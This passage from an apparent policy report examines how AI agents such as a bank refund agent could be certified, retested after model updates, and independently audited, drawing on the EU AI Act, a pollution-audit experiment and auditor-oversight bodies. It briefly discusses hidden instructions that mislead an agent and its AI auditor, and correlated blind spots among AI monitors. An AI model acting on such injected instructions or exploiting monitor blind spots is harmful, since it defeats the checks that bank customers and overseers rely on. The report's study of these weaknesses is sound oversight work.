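Customers should also still get their refunds when a certificate lapses. The contract could let the agent keep drafting decisions while employees approve every payment. A prescription service would send its patients to a doctor.

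### The EU's test of substantial modification

The AI Act's rules on modification apply to high-risk systems, such as a lending agent that scores applicants, but not to the refund agent. The lending agent's provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

A lender that starts using the agent to set life insurance prices has clearly changed the agent's purpose. A change of model is harder to judge. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a vendor that replaces the model in a hiring tool with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate, and concludes that whether this counts depends on what the original assessment anticipated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* page points towards a strict reading, since it covers any change that "may affect"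 compliance and gives a change of operating system as an example. On that reading, an unplanned change of model would nearly always count.

An exemption covers systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. It doesn't obviously cover a supplier's new model, which isn't something the agent learned. But a planned replacement can still fall outside the definition, so providers have a reason to write very broad plans. Providers assess themselves for credit and benefits, so no outsider has to approve the plan first.

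Schnurr suggests that authorities consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. He also describes a hospital where one vendor's planned recalibration of its risk score worsens another vendor's alarm system, which relies on that score. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. The Commission's required guidelines on these issues were still in preparation in June 2026.

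Responsibility for a change depends on who made it. If the vendor adopts a new model, it remains the provider and carries out any new assessment. If the lender replaces the model and the change is substantial, the lender becomes the provider, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page. The vendor must then give the lender technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

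The law is less clear when the model's developer changes the model behind the API. Article 25 covers any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, but the developer may not know that the lending agent exists. Authorities would probably turn first to the vendor, which put the agent on the market. Since July 2026, the article has explicitly required the provider and the supplier of an AI model to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The article doesn't specifically mention notice of changes, and Schnurr finds little in the Act about how companies should tell each other about modifications. That makes the notice clause suggested earlier for the vendor's contract more important.

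### Retesting after a model update

If the refund agent's vendor moves to its supplier's next model, the vendor doesn't have to repeat every test. The program that enforces the €200 limit hasn't changed, so a short check that it still receives and rejects requests above the limit is enough. According to Schnurr, EU product guidance likewise doesn't require new tests of aspects that a modification doesn't change.

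Everything that depends on the model's judgement needs a new test, including exact amounts, identity checks, complaints and resistance to attack. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The permanent set allows a comparison with the old version, and the fresh set shows whether the vendor has just tuned the agent to familiar cases. The bank should also retest the employees who approve payments, since the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

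*RADE* offers a simple measure of how much has changed:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as pay, refuse or refer to an employee. D is the share of requests for which the two versions choose differently. The same version can also choose differently when given the same request again, so the tester should first run the old version twice. If those runs differ in 4% of cases and the old and new versions differ in 6%, the update accounts for only about two percentage points. The tester should review the changed outcomes, but they aren't necessarily worse. D misses a refund of €35 that should be €31.50, because both count as "pay".

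The tester therefore needs a definition of regression before the retest starts. A reasonable one for the bank would include:

- any payment above the limit, even once
- a higher failure rate in any important group of cases, even if the average improves
- a change of format that another program can't read

The second item matters because an overall average can hide losses in one group of cases. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% for domestic refunds but rises from 1% to 3% for foreign-currency refunds, which make up a tenth of cases. The overall error rate still falls from 1% to 0.75%. *CASPER* (2026) supports checking for regression in groups of related cases, since a single case is too noisy and the overall average is too coarse.

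In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how common such hidden losses are. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, and counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still made mistakes, so this percentage may not apply to refund work.

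Their results also show that one run per case is a poor way to detect regressions. Across all their comparisons, 202 results got reliably worse, but a single run of each version showed a drop in only 87 of them. Single runs also showed 88 drops that weren't reliable regressions. Formatting made a large difference too. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader forgave small formatting differences. A payment service might reject a request because of formatting differences that a customer might not notice.

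Rare failures are harder still. Suppose the old version got 0.1% of amounts wrong and the new one gets 0.2% wrong. If all runs are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong amounts is:

| Runs in the retest | If the rate is still 0.1% | If it has doubled to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.2% |

A clean retest of 300 runs is therefore very weak evidence that nothing has changed. Requiring 3,000 runs without a failure would catch the worse version but would also reject the unchanged one 95% of the time. To catch a doubling 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester needs about 9,100 runs and should treat 15 or more wrong amounts as a regression. This assumes the old rate is known exactly. If that rate is also estimated from a test, each version needs roughly 18,000 runs.

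At the customer-service prices given earlier, 9,100 runs would cost about $1,400–4,000. Collecting that many real cases would take longer, three months if employees recheck 100 refunds a day.

### Pinning a version

The vendor can avoid some of this by pinning the model, which means calling one exact version instead of whichever is newest. Pinning prevents surprises like ChatGPT's sudden flattery and makes clear which version the certificate covers. But the supplier's infrastructure can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes faults in 2025 to the company's infrastructure. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which may have been due to an unannounced change or ordinary randomness.

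Pinning also creates a security risk. In the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, attackers succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. A bank that kept the older model to protect its certificate would give up that improvement and allow fraudsters more time to study an unchanged target. The change control plan should therefore include an emergency procedure for security fixes. The vendor could install a fix at once if the bank lowers the limit to €20 and has employees approve every payment until the full retest is complete.

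A vendor that rents a model can't keep the same version forever. Xu and Wu note that suppliers retire old models on published schedules, and that customers must move to a successor or lose access. A certificate shouldn't run past the retirement date of the model it names. A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it as long as it likes, but is then responsible for keeping it secure.

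### Honest, costly or shallow?

The argument for retesting an agent after every change is that its certificate otherwise describes a version customers no longer use. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days. InfoQ reports that Anthropic, after a failure of its own, promised to test every change to its agent's main instructions more broadly and then release it gradually.

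Schnurr worries that if too many updates trigger a costly reassessment, companies may put off improvements, including ones that make their systems safer. The concern is reasonable, though companies that would pay for reassessments, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared. For a refund agent, finding skilled attackers and people to read trajectories every week would be much harder than paying the model fees, which would come to about $23,000–69,000 a year for 3,000 runs a week.

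That shortage leads to the other objection, that fast tests become shallow. A vendor under pressure will automate the tests that are easy to automate and rerun them until everyone trusts a passing result. Anthropic's tests before the Claude Code problems were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by new instructions. This objection seems more serious, because a fast test that the agent always passes can do more harm than an expiry date everyone knows is crude.

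An evaluator can find out how much the quick tests miss by running the full test on a random sample of updates. Suppose the vendor makes 50 minor updates in a year and the evaluator samples ten. If five of the 50 contain a regression that the quick tests missed, the evaluator has a 69% chance of picking at least one of them. The vendor won't know in advance which updates will get the full test, so it has a reason to prepare all 50 properly.

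## Who should audit the agent, who should pay, and who checks the auditor?

A surprise retest achieves little if the evaluator would rather not report what it finds. The security executive Lenny Zeltser pointed out about AIUC-1 that when vendors pick their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be quick and lenient if they want repeat business. The vendor usually negotiates the scope too, and other vendors may avoid an evaluator with a reputation for being strict.

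Some accountants have even faked the work. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged the audit firm BF Borgers with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million. A dishonest evaluator could just as easily relabel its report on version 3.2 of an agent as a report on version 3.3.

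### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit. The factories in the experiment hired private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.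 Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
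- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, engineers also repeated readings at some plants that still used it. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

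Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants about six months after the last audits. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from an honest report.

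Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, software now picks the auditor and factories pay a fixed amount.

### Would the same system work for AI agents?

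Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this comparison wasn't randomised. They expect the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no re-checks, and factories would still look for lenient auditors without random assignment.

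Re-checks of an agent are harder to interpret than re-checks of a chimney. Two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should usually get similar readings, but an agent can act differently each time. If an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and two evaluators each run 1,000 independent cases, one could find seven errors and the other 13 without either being careless. An overseer can avoid this problem by regrading the first evaluator's recorded runs, which don't change.

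An overseer could also plant a fault, for example by giving the evaluator a copy of the refund agent with a limit of €2,000 instead of €200, and see whether the report mentions it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts in which the person paying for a report secretly changes something and checks whether the report reflects the change. Such changes are much easier to make to software than to a factory.

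The risk of discovery rises quickly with the number of false reports. If the overseer has a 20% chance of re-checking each report, it has an 89% chance of re-checking at least one of ten faked reports (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Random assignment would need some changes. An expert on payments may know nothing about blood thinners, so the lottery should include only evaluators with the right expertise. A new evaluator also takes time to learn an agent's tools and policy. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

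The hardest part to copy is that the audits were compulsory. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they didn't submit one. Even so, roughly 30% filed no report in a given year. Some disputed that the rule applied to them, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file. A vendor seeking a voluntary certificate can go elsewhere if it dislikes its assigned evaluator.

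| Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Main weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Lenient evaluators win more work | Another body re-checks a sample of reports |
| Each bank that buys the agent | Every bank pays for the same tests, and small banks have little influence over the vendor | Banks share the cost and the report |
| A central fund, with random assignment | Vendors can avoid a voluntary scheme | A legal duty, or large buyers that insist on it |
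| A public authority | It may lack expertise or face political pressure | The authority publishes its methods and results |

The central fund seems best for product tests that many banks need, as long as a supervisor or a group of large banks requires vendors to take part.

### Three kinds of independence

Changing who pays isn't enough if the auditor shares the agent's weaknesses or relies on records that the vendor can rewrite. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on three scales, which cover who controls the auditor, what technology it uses and what evidence it relies on. An earlier section used the first scale to compare reviews of public services.

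| Grade | Control of the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the agent can't change but the provider can |
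| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Records that nobody can change unnoticed after the system seals them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No shared AI component, and a separate source of data | Records that the provider also can't fabricate before the system seals them |

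The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, because somebody who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the same model as the agent and accepts the agent's account of events, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If either side won't reveal which model it uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1. A named person must sign the opinion, even if AI systems did much of the work.

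Suppose the refund agent's vendor pays an outside firm to audit the agent. The firm uses its own tools and another company's model, but reads the vendor's ordinary logs. The grades are 2 for the firm, 2 for its model and tools, and 1 for the logs, so the audit gets the lowest grade, 1. Hiring a more prestigious firm wouldn't change this, but sealing the logs would raise the audit's grade to 2.

Existing rules on auditor independence mostly concern control. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared technology or altered evidence. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor also omits both.

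### Auditors built on the same model

Companies increasingly use AI agents as auditors, because an agent can check every transaction instead of a sample. Suppose the refund agent counts a 30-day return period from purchase, when the bank's policy counts it from delivery. An auditor built on the same model may well misread the clause the same way and approve the wrongful refusals. Hidden instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead the auditor, which is why AgentDojo grades agents with conventional code rather than a model.

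Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering to show how much an auditor's independence could matter. They assume that the agent and its auditor each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of these misses have a common cause. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100. The auditor also misses the 90 with a common cause but catches nearly all of the other ten, or about 9.9% of the agent's misses. An equally skilled auditor whose misses were independent of the agent's would catch 90%.

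The paper also assumes that an internal audit team reports 60% of the faults its AI auditor catches. The audit then reveals 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the faults that the agent missed. Nobody has measured this 60%, or the 90% of misses assumed to have a common cause. If the common-cause share is anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the team reports 40–80% of what the auditor catches, the audit reveals between 2.0% and 15.7% of the missed faults.

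The calculation also leaves out any faults that the human auditors find themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that their numbers describe the model and aren't evidence about any real agent. The 5.9% applies only to faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs. The audit finds none of the other two kinds of fault in their example, such as an operator rewriting the log, because the model assumes that only tamper-evident records would reveal them.

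Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little because, like repeated runs of one scenario, they tend to miss the same problems. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 100 auditors are equivalent to just under two independent ones.

Auditors from different companies help more, but they can still miss the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. They calculate that up to 46% of the judges' misses could have a common cause, compared with the 0.5–5% that engineers expect from electronic safety systems of different designs. Those judges were grading text, so the figure for auditors could be quite different.

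An ordinary program can do some of the checking instead. For the refund agent, a short one could recalculate every amount from the original card transaction. It doesn't share an AI model with the agent, but it will repeat errors in the data if both use the same feed. It will also fail if its author misunderstood the refund policy in the same way as the person who set up the agent.

Under the paper's assumptions, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model finds 8.9% of faults of the kind it is worst at finding, while an internal team with separate technology and the strongest records finds 51.6%. The internal team's lowest grade is 1, yet it does better than an audit graded 2 on all three scales, which finds 45.8%. Under a more cautious assumption about the separate technology, the internal team finds 30.6% and does worse than that audit. A certificate should therefore state all three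 grades, because the lowest one alone can mislead.

### Tamper-evident records

If the vendor can edit the agent's logs, it can delete the record of a wrong refund before the evaluator arrives. Hashing lets the evaluator detect such tampering, though it doesn't prevent it. Software computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and combines the hashes into a single code. An outside witness keeps a copy of that code. If someone later changes or deletes a record, the code recomputed from the log will no longer match the witness's copy.

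This doesn't stop the vendor from writing a false record before the software seals it. For the highest grade, the agent has to run inside a secure enclave, the isolated processor area described earlier. The hardware attests to which code ran, and each tool call carries a signature that only this code could have made. These checks show where a record came from but not that the agent behaved correctly, and they fail if somebody breaks the hardware's security.

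A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that computed hashes of material at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the material, and in 74 of these cases the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. Each hash was correct for the part the software had read. Similarly, the refund agent's log might pass every check but omit the longest conversations, which probably include the most difficult disputes. Each record should therefore show whether the recording finished, which cases it covers, and which it excludes and why.

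Durable records also preserve customers' personal data, so Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest sealing only the records that the auditor's opinion depends on. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident.

### New American rules

Several new American rules deal with AI audits, but some cover only frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models.

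California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification organizations. In July, Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

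The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, leading companies agreed to internal monitoring, safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary and limited to frontier models.

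The companies did not set dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

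| Rule | Whom it covers | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Bodies that assess AI systems and models | Such a body could assess the agent |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | The agent's auditor might have to meet its standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Major frontier developers | No audit of the agent, but possibly of the company that supplies its model |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed up voluntarily | The same |

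The Illinois law and the Accord therefore don't require anyone to test an agent that pays refunds, renews prescriptions or decides on benefits. An audit of the model's developer could give the agent's evaluator useful information about the model, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor had given the agent the wrong refund policy. California's laws could be more relevant to agents in regulated sectors because they aren't confined to frontier developers.

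### Supporters and critics

Newsom and the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, both argue that states have to protect the public while the federal government does too little, according to StateScoop. A registry would also help small banks, which currently have no easy way to tell a competent AI auditor from a company that only markets itself well.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, has argued against mandatory third-party audits of AI because the standards auditors would need are still immature. It prefers companies to assess the impact of their own systems. Its objection has some merit, since the UK technology ministry also found that standards were still developing, and auditors without a common standard have to choose their own pass marks. But the objection applies much less to a registry, because auditors can be required to disclose their financial ties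 to clients even without an agreed way to test agents.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, stresses that the value of an AI assessment depends on what it covers and how independent the assessor is. The Accord leaves both open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the Accord but criticises it for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing, or choose a scope that left out the main risks.

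Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, transparent methods and independent reviews of the assessors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that require it. She also praises the joint certification from AIUC and the American accountants' institute, and Schellman audits against the AIUC-1 standard.

Her criticism is still correct, and the December deadlines only partly address it. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum internal standards are due, so an auditor could start without knowing which standards it will audit against. Because each company sets its own standards, passing the audit could mean something different at each one.

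### An overseer for AI auditors

Accountants faced similar questions after large frauds at the American companies Enron and WorldCom. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that the SEC supervises. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Its inspectors examine individual audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

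The PCAOB's record shows that auditors need checking, but that checking them doesn't completely solve the problem. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors often choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The audit firm BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB while it was faking its work.

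Congress also left the basic conflict of interest in place, since companies still choose and pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

Inspections also need to be a surprise. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff improved the files beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The Gujarat re-checks were unannounced for the same reason, though Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers could also start to collude with auditors over time.

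An overseer for AI auditors could use some checks that financial inspectors don't have. If an evaluator says it ran 3,000 tests, the model supplier's usage records should show roughly that amount of activity. The overseer could also regrade a random sample of the recorded runs and test evaluators on agents with planted faults. It should publish both how often each evaluator misses a fault and how often it reports one that isn't there, since an evaluator could avoid missing faults by flagging everything.

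The overseer's tools also need scrutiny. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 review by Britain's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest accounting firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. If an overseer regrades tests with the same AI model the evaluator used, it may approve the evaluator's mistakes.

A fee on every certificate could pay for this work, so that no single vendor would control the overseer's budget. California's registry could be a starting point, but it may not exist until 2029. Until then, a bank that buys the refund agent can ask for the recorded test runs, pick a fifth of them at random and pay someone with no ties to the vendor or its evaluator to regrade them.

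## Could agents be audited at scale?

A bank that wants an outside auditor to regrade its evaluator's test runs has to find one who knows how to do it. If every agent that moves money, renews prescriptions or handles benefit claims needed an outside audit, there could be far more work than today's auditors can do.

### How many auditors are there?

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, estimates that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance in 2024. They employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in.

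Only some of these people could test a refund agent independently. Of the 524 firms, 225 develop AI, 182 sell assurance alongside other services and 33 check AI they have adopted. The other 84 specialise in assurance, up from 17 in a government study published in 2023. Specialists and AI developers together employ 96% of the workforce, but DSIT doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. Much of what the firms sell is advice, training or software rather than independent testing.

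The official projections for 2035 differ so widely because they describe different futures. According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a summary by the consultancy that did the analysis for DSIT, the market would reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing about as fast as in the previous five years, even with many of today's barriers in place. That means growth of about 18.5% a year from 2024. The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives £18.8 billion, on the assumption that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. This would take growth of about 30.5% a year. The roadmap contains no calculation for the higher figure, so it is closer to an ambition than a forecast. (A think tank's estimate of over £18 billion by 2030, in Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, is separate.)

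### Britain's plan for a profession

The roadmap lists four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers can't easily judge quality, and the roadmap cites a finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law and standards, so they train their own auditors. Clients hold back information because they fear leaks or don't know what an auditor needs. Assurance firms also have too little funding and too few opportunities to develop new tests with the companies that build AI.

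The government considered three ways to improve quality:

| Model | What somebody checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | An auditor's skills and conduct | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | It depends on courses and qualifications that barely exist |
| Certify processes | One method, such as a bias audit | Different firms' results become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and may fix a method before experts agree on it |
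| Accredit firms | Whether a firm works competently and impartially | Buyers can look up credible firms | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

It chose to start with people, probably auditors, because auditing is relatively mature. This is a reasonable first step, though a qualified auditor can still run a weak test.

Progress has been slow. The consortium meant to build the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial period of one year. It will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that auditors need, according to *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement by BCS, the professional body that leads the consortium. All three were still under way in September, according to *One year on*, a conference programme from techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

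The roadmap also promised an £11 million innovation fund that would take its first applications in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still describing the fund as opening for applications. The main result so far is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the fund. If its funding comes out of the £11 million, only about £500,000 is left for everyone else. The centre will develop testing methods and help companies validate their tools, which could improve every auditor's work, but certifying agents isn't among its tasks.

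### What an auditor has to know

In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each.

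Few people are expert in all three, so Groves and colleagues favour teams of specialists. The specialists also have to understand each other. A lawyer may know when a bank owes a customer a refund, but an engineer has to turn that rule into a test case, and each has to notice when the other has misunderstood. A small audit firm may not be able to afford both a lawyer and an engineer.

Experience with other kinds of AI may not help much either. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, many of the people in DSIT's count would need retraining before they could audit an agent.

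Nearly all the interviewees wanted some form of certification for assurers, but they disagreed about who should provide it. People from several organisations thought their own was best placed to lead on standards. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, so that an auditor could qualify for finance without also qualifying for social media.

A qualification is worth less if the standard behind it is vague. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with either minimal or enormous effort. Training more people to check such criteria would produce more certificates, but buyers would not learn much more about the agents.

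### The queue for medical devices

Europe has already tried to expand a certification system quickly. When its stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale, but few notified bodies had permission to issue them. The *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, lists 18 such bodies in 2020 and 50 in 2024. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) lists 52.

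The table uses figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all these bodies for the European Commission.

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 1,616 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 | 17,087 |
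| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 18,089 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

The difference is only a rough measure of the queue. Applications include those that bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, and one application can lead to several certificates. A few bodies also changed how they count, which is why the number of applications fell slightly.

IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises results on medical device certification that the European Commission published in August 2025. For a certificate covering both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, 60% of certification bodies took 13–18 months from signing the contract, and another 29% took 19–24 months. A vendor might replace its agent's model several times in that period.

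Manufacturers contributed to the delays along with the notified bodies, accounting for 58% of the time on average. The most common reason for refusing an application, at 39%, was that it was incomplete. Better documents from vendors could therefore shorten a queue for agents without adding auditors.

By the end of 2025 the problem had partly reversed. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients, and that 48 had manufacturers asking to submit their files later. The EU had extended its deadlines in 2023, to the end of 2027 or 2028 for most existing devices, so manufacturers had less reason to hurry. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies had fewer staff because they had less work. But 22 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates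 had finished moving their devices to the new rules. Many manufacturers could therefore apply shortly before the deadline, to bodies with fewer staff.

Reassessments also take up a lot of capacity. By February 2026, about 53% of the medical device certificates that bodies had issued were first-time certificates. Agents change more often than most medical devices, so their certifiers could easily spend most of their time on products they had already certified.

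It is unclear how many notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming their national authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies. These delays affect medical agents most, because providers of credit and benefits systems assess their own systems.

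### A capacity estimate

The number of auditors that agents would need depends on four quantities and the length of a working year:

people = agents × (days per full audit + retests per year × days per retest) ÷ working days per person

Suppose British organisations use 10,000 agents that need a certificate. Each agent gets one full audit and six retests a year, and each auditor has 200 days a year for this work. These figures and most of the person-days below are round numbers for illustration. The 65 days for scenarios come from the earlier estimate of 500 hours to write 3,000.

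| Task | Full audit, days | Each retest, days | Total per year, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and check scenarios | 65 | 8 | 113 |
| Attack the agent | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Read trajectories and regrade runs | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Check documents, interview staff and write the report | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Total | 120 | 20 | 240 |

The 10,000 agents would need 12,000 full-time auditors (10,000 × 240 ÷ 200), almost as many people as work in all of British AI assurance. If one in ten of that workforce can test agents independently, there are about 1,260 auditors, enough for about 1,050 agents. If their number grew by 18.5% a year, in line with the lower market projection, it would take 13 years to reach 12,000. At 30.5% a year, it would take more than eight years.

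For a rough comparison, the 52 notified bodies for medical devices issued an average of about 110 certificates each in the year to February 2026. At that rate, certifying 10,000 agents once a year would take about 90 bodies, not counting retests.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 1,000 agents: 1,200 people | 100,000 agents: 120,000 people |
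| Days per full audit | 120 | 40 days: 8,000 people | 250 days: 18,500 people |
| Retests per year | 6 | 1 retest: 7,000 people | 50 retests: 56,000 people |
| Days per retest | 20 | 5 days: 7,500 people | 40 days: 18,000 people |
| Working days per person | 200 | 220 days: 10,900 people | 150 days: 16,000 people |

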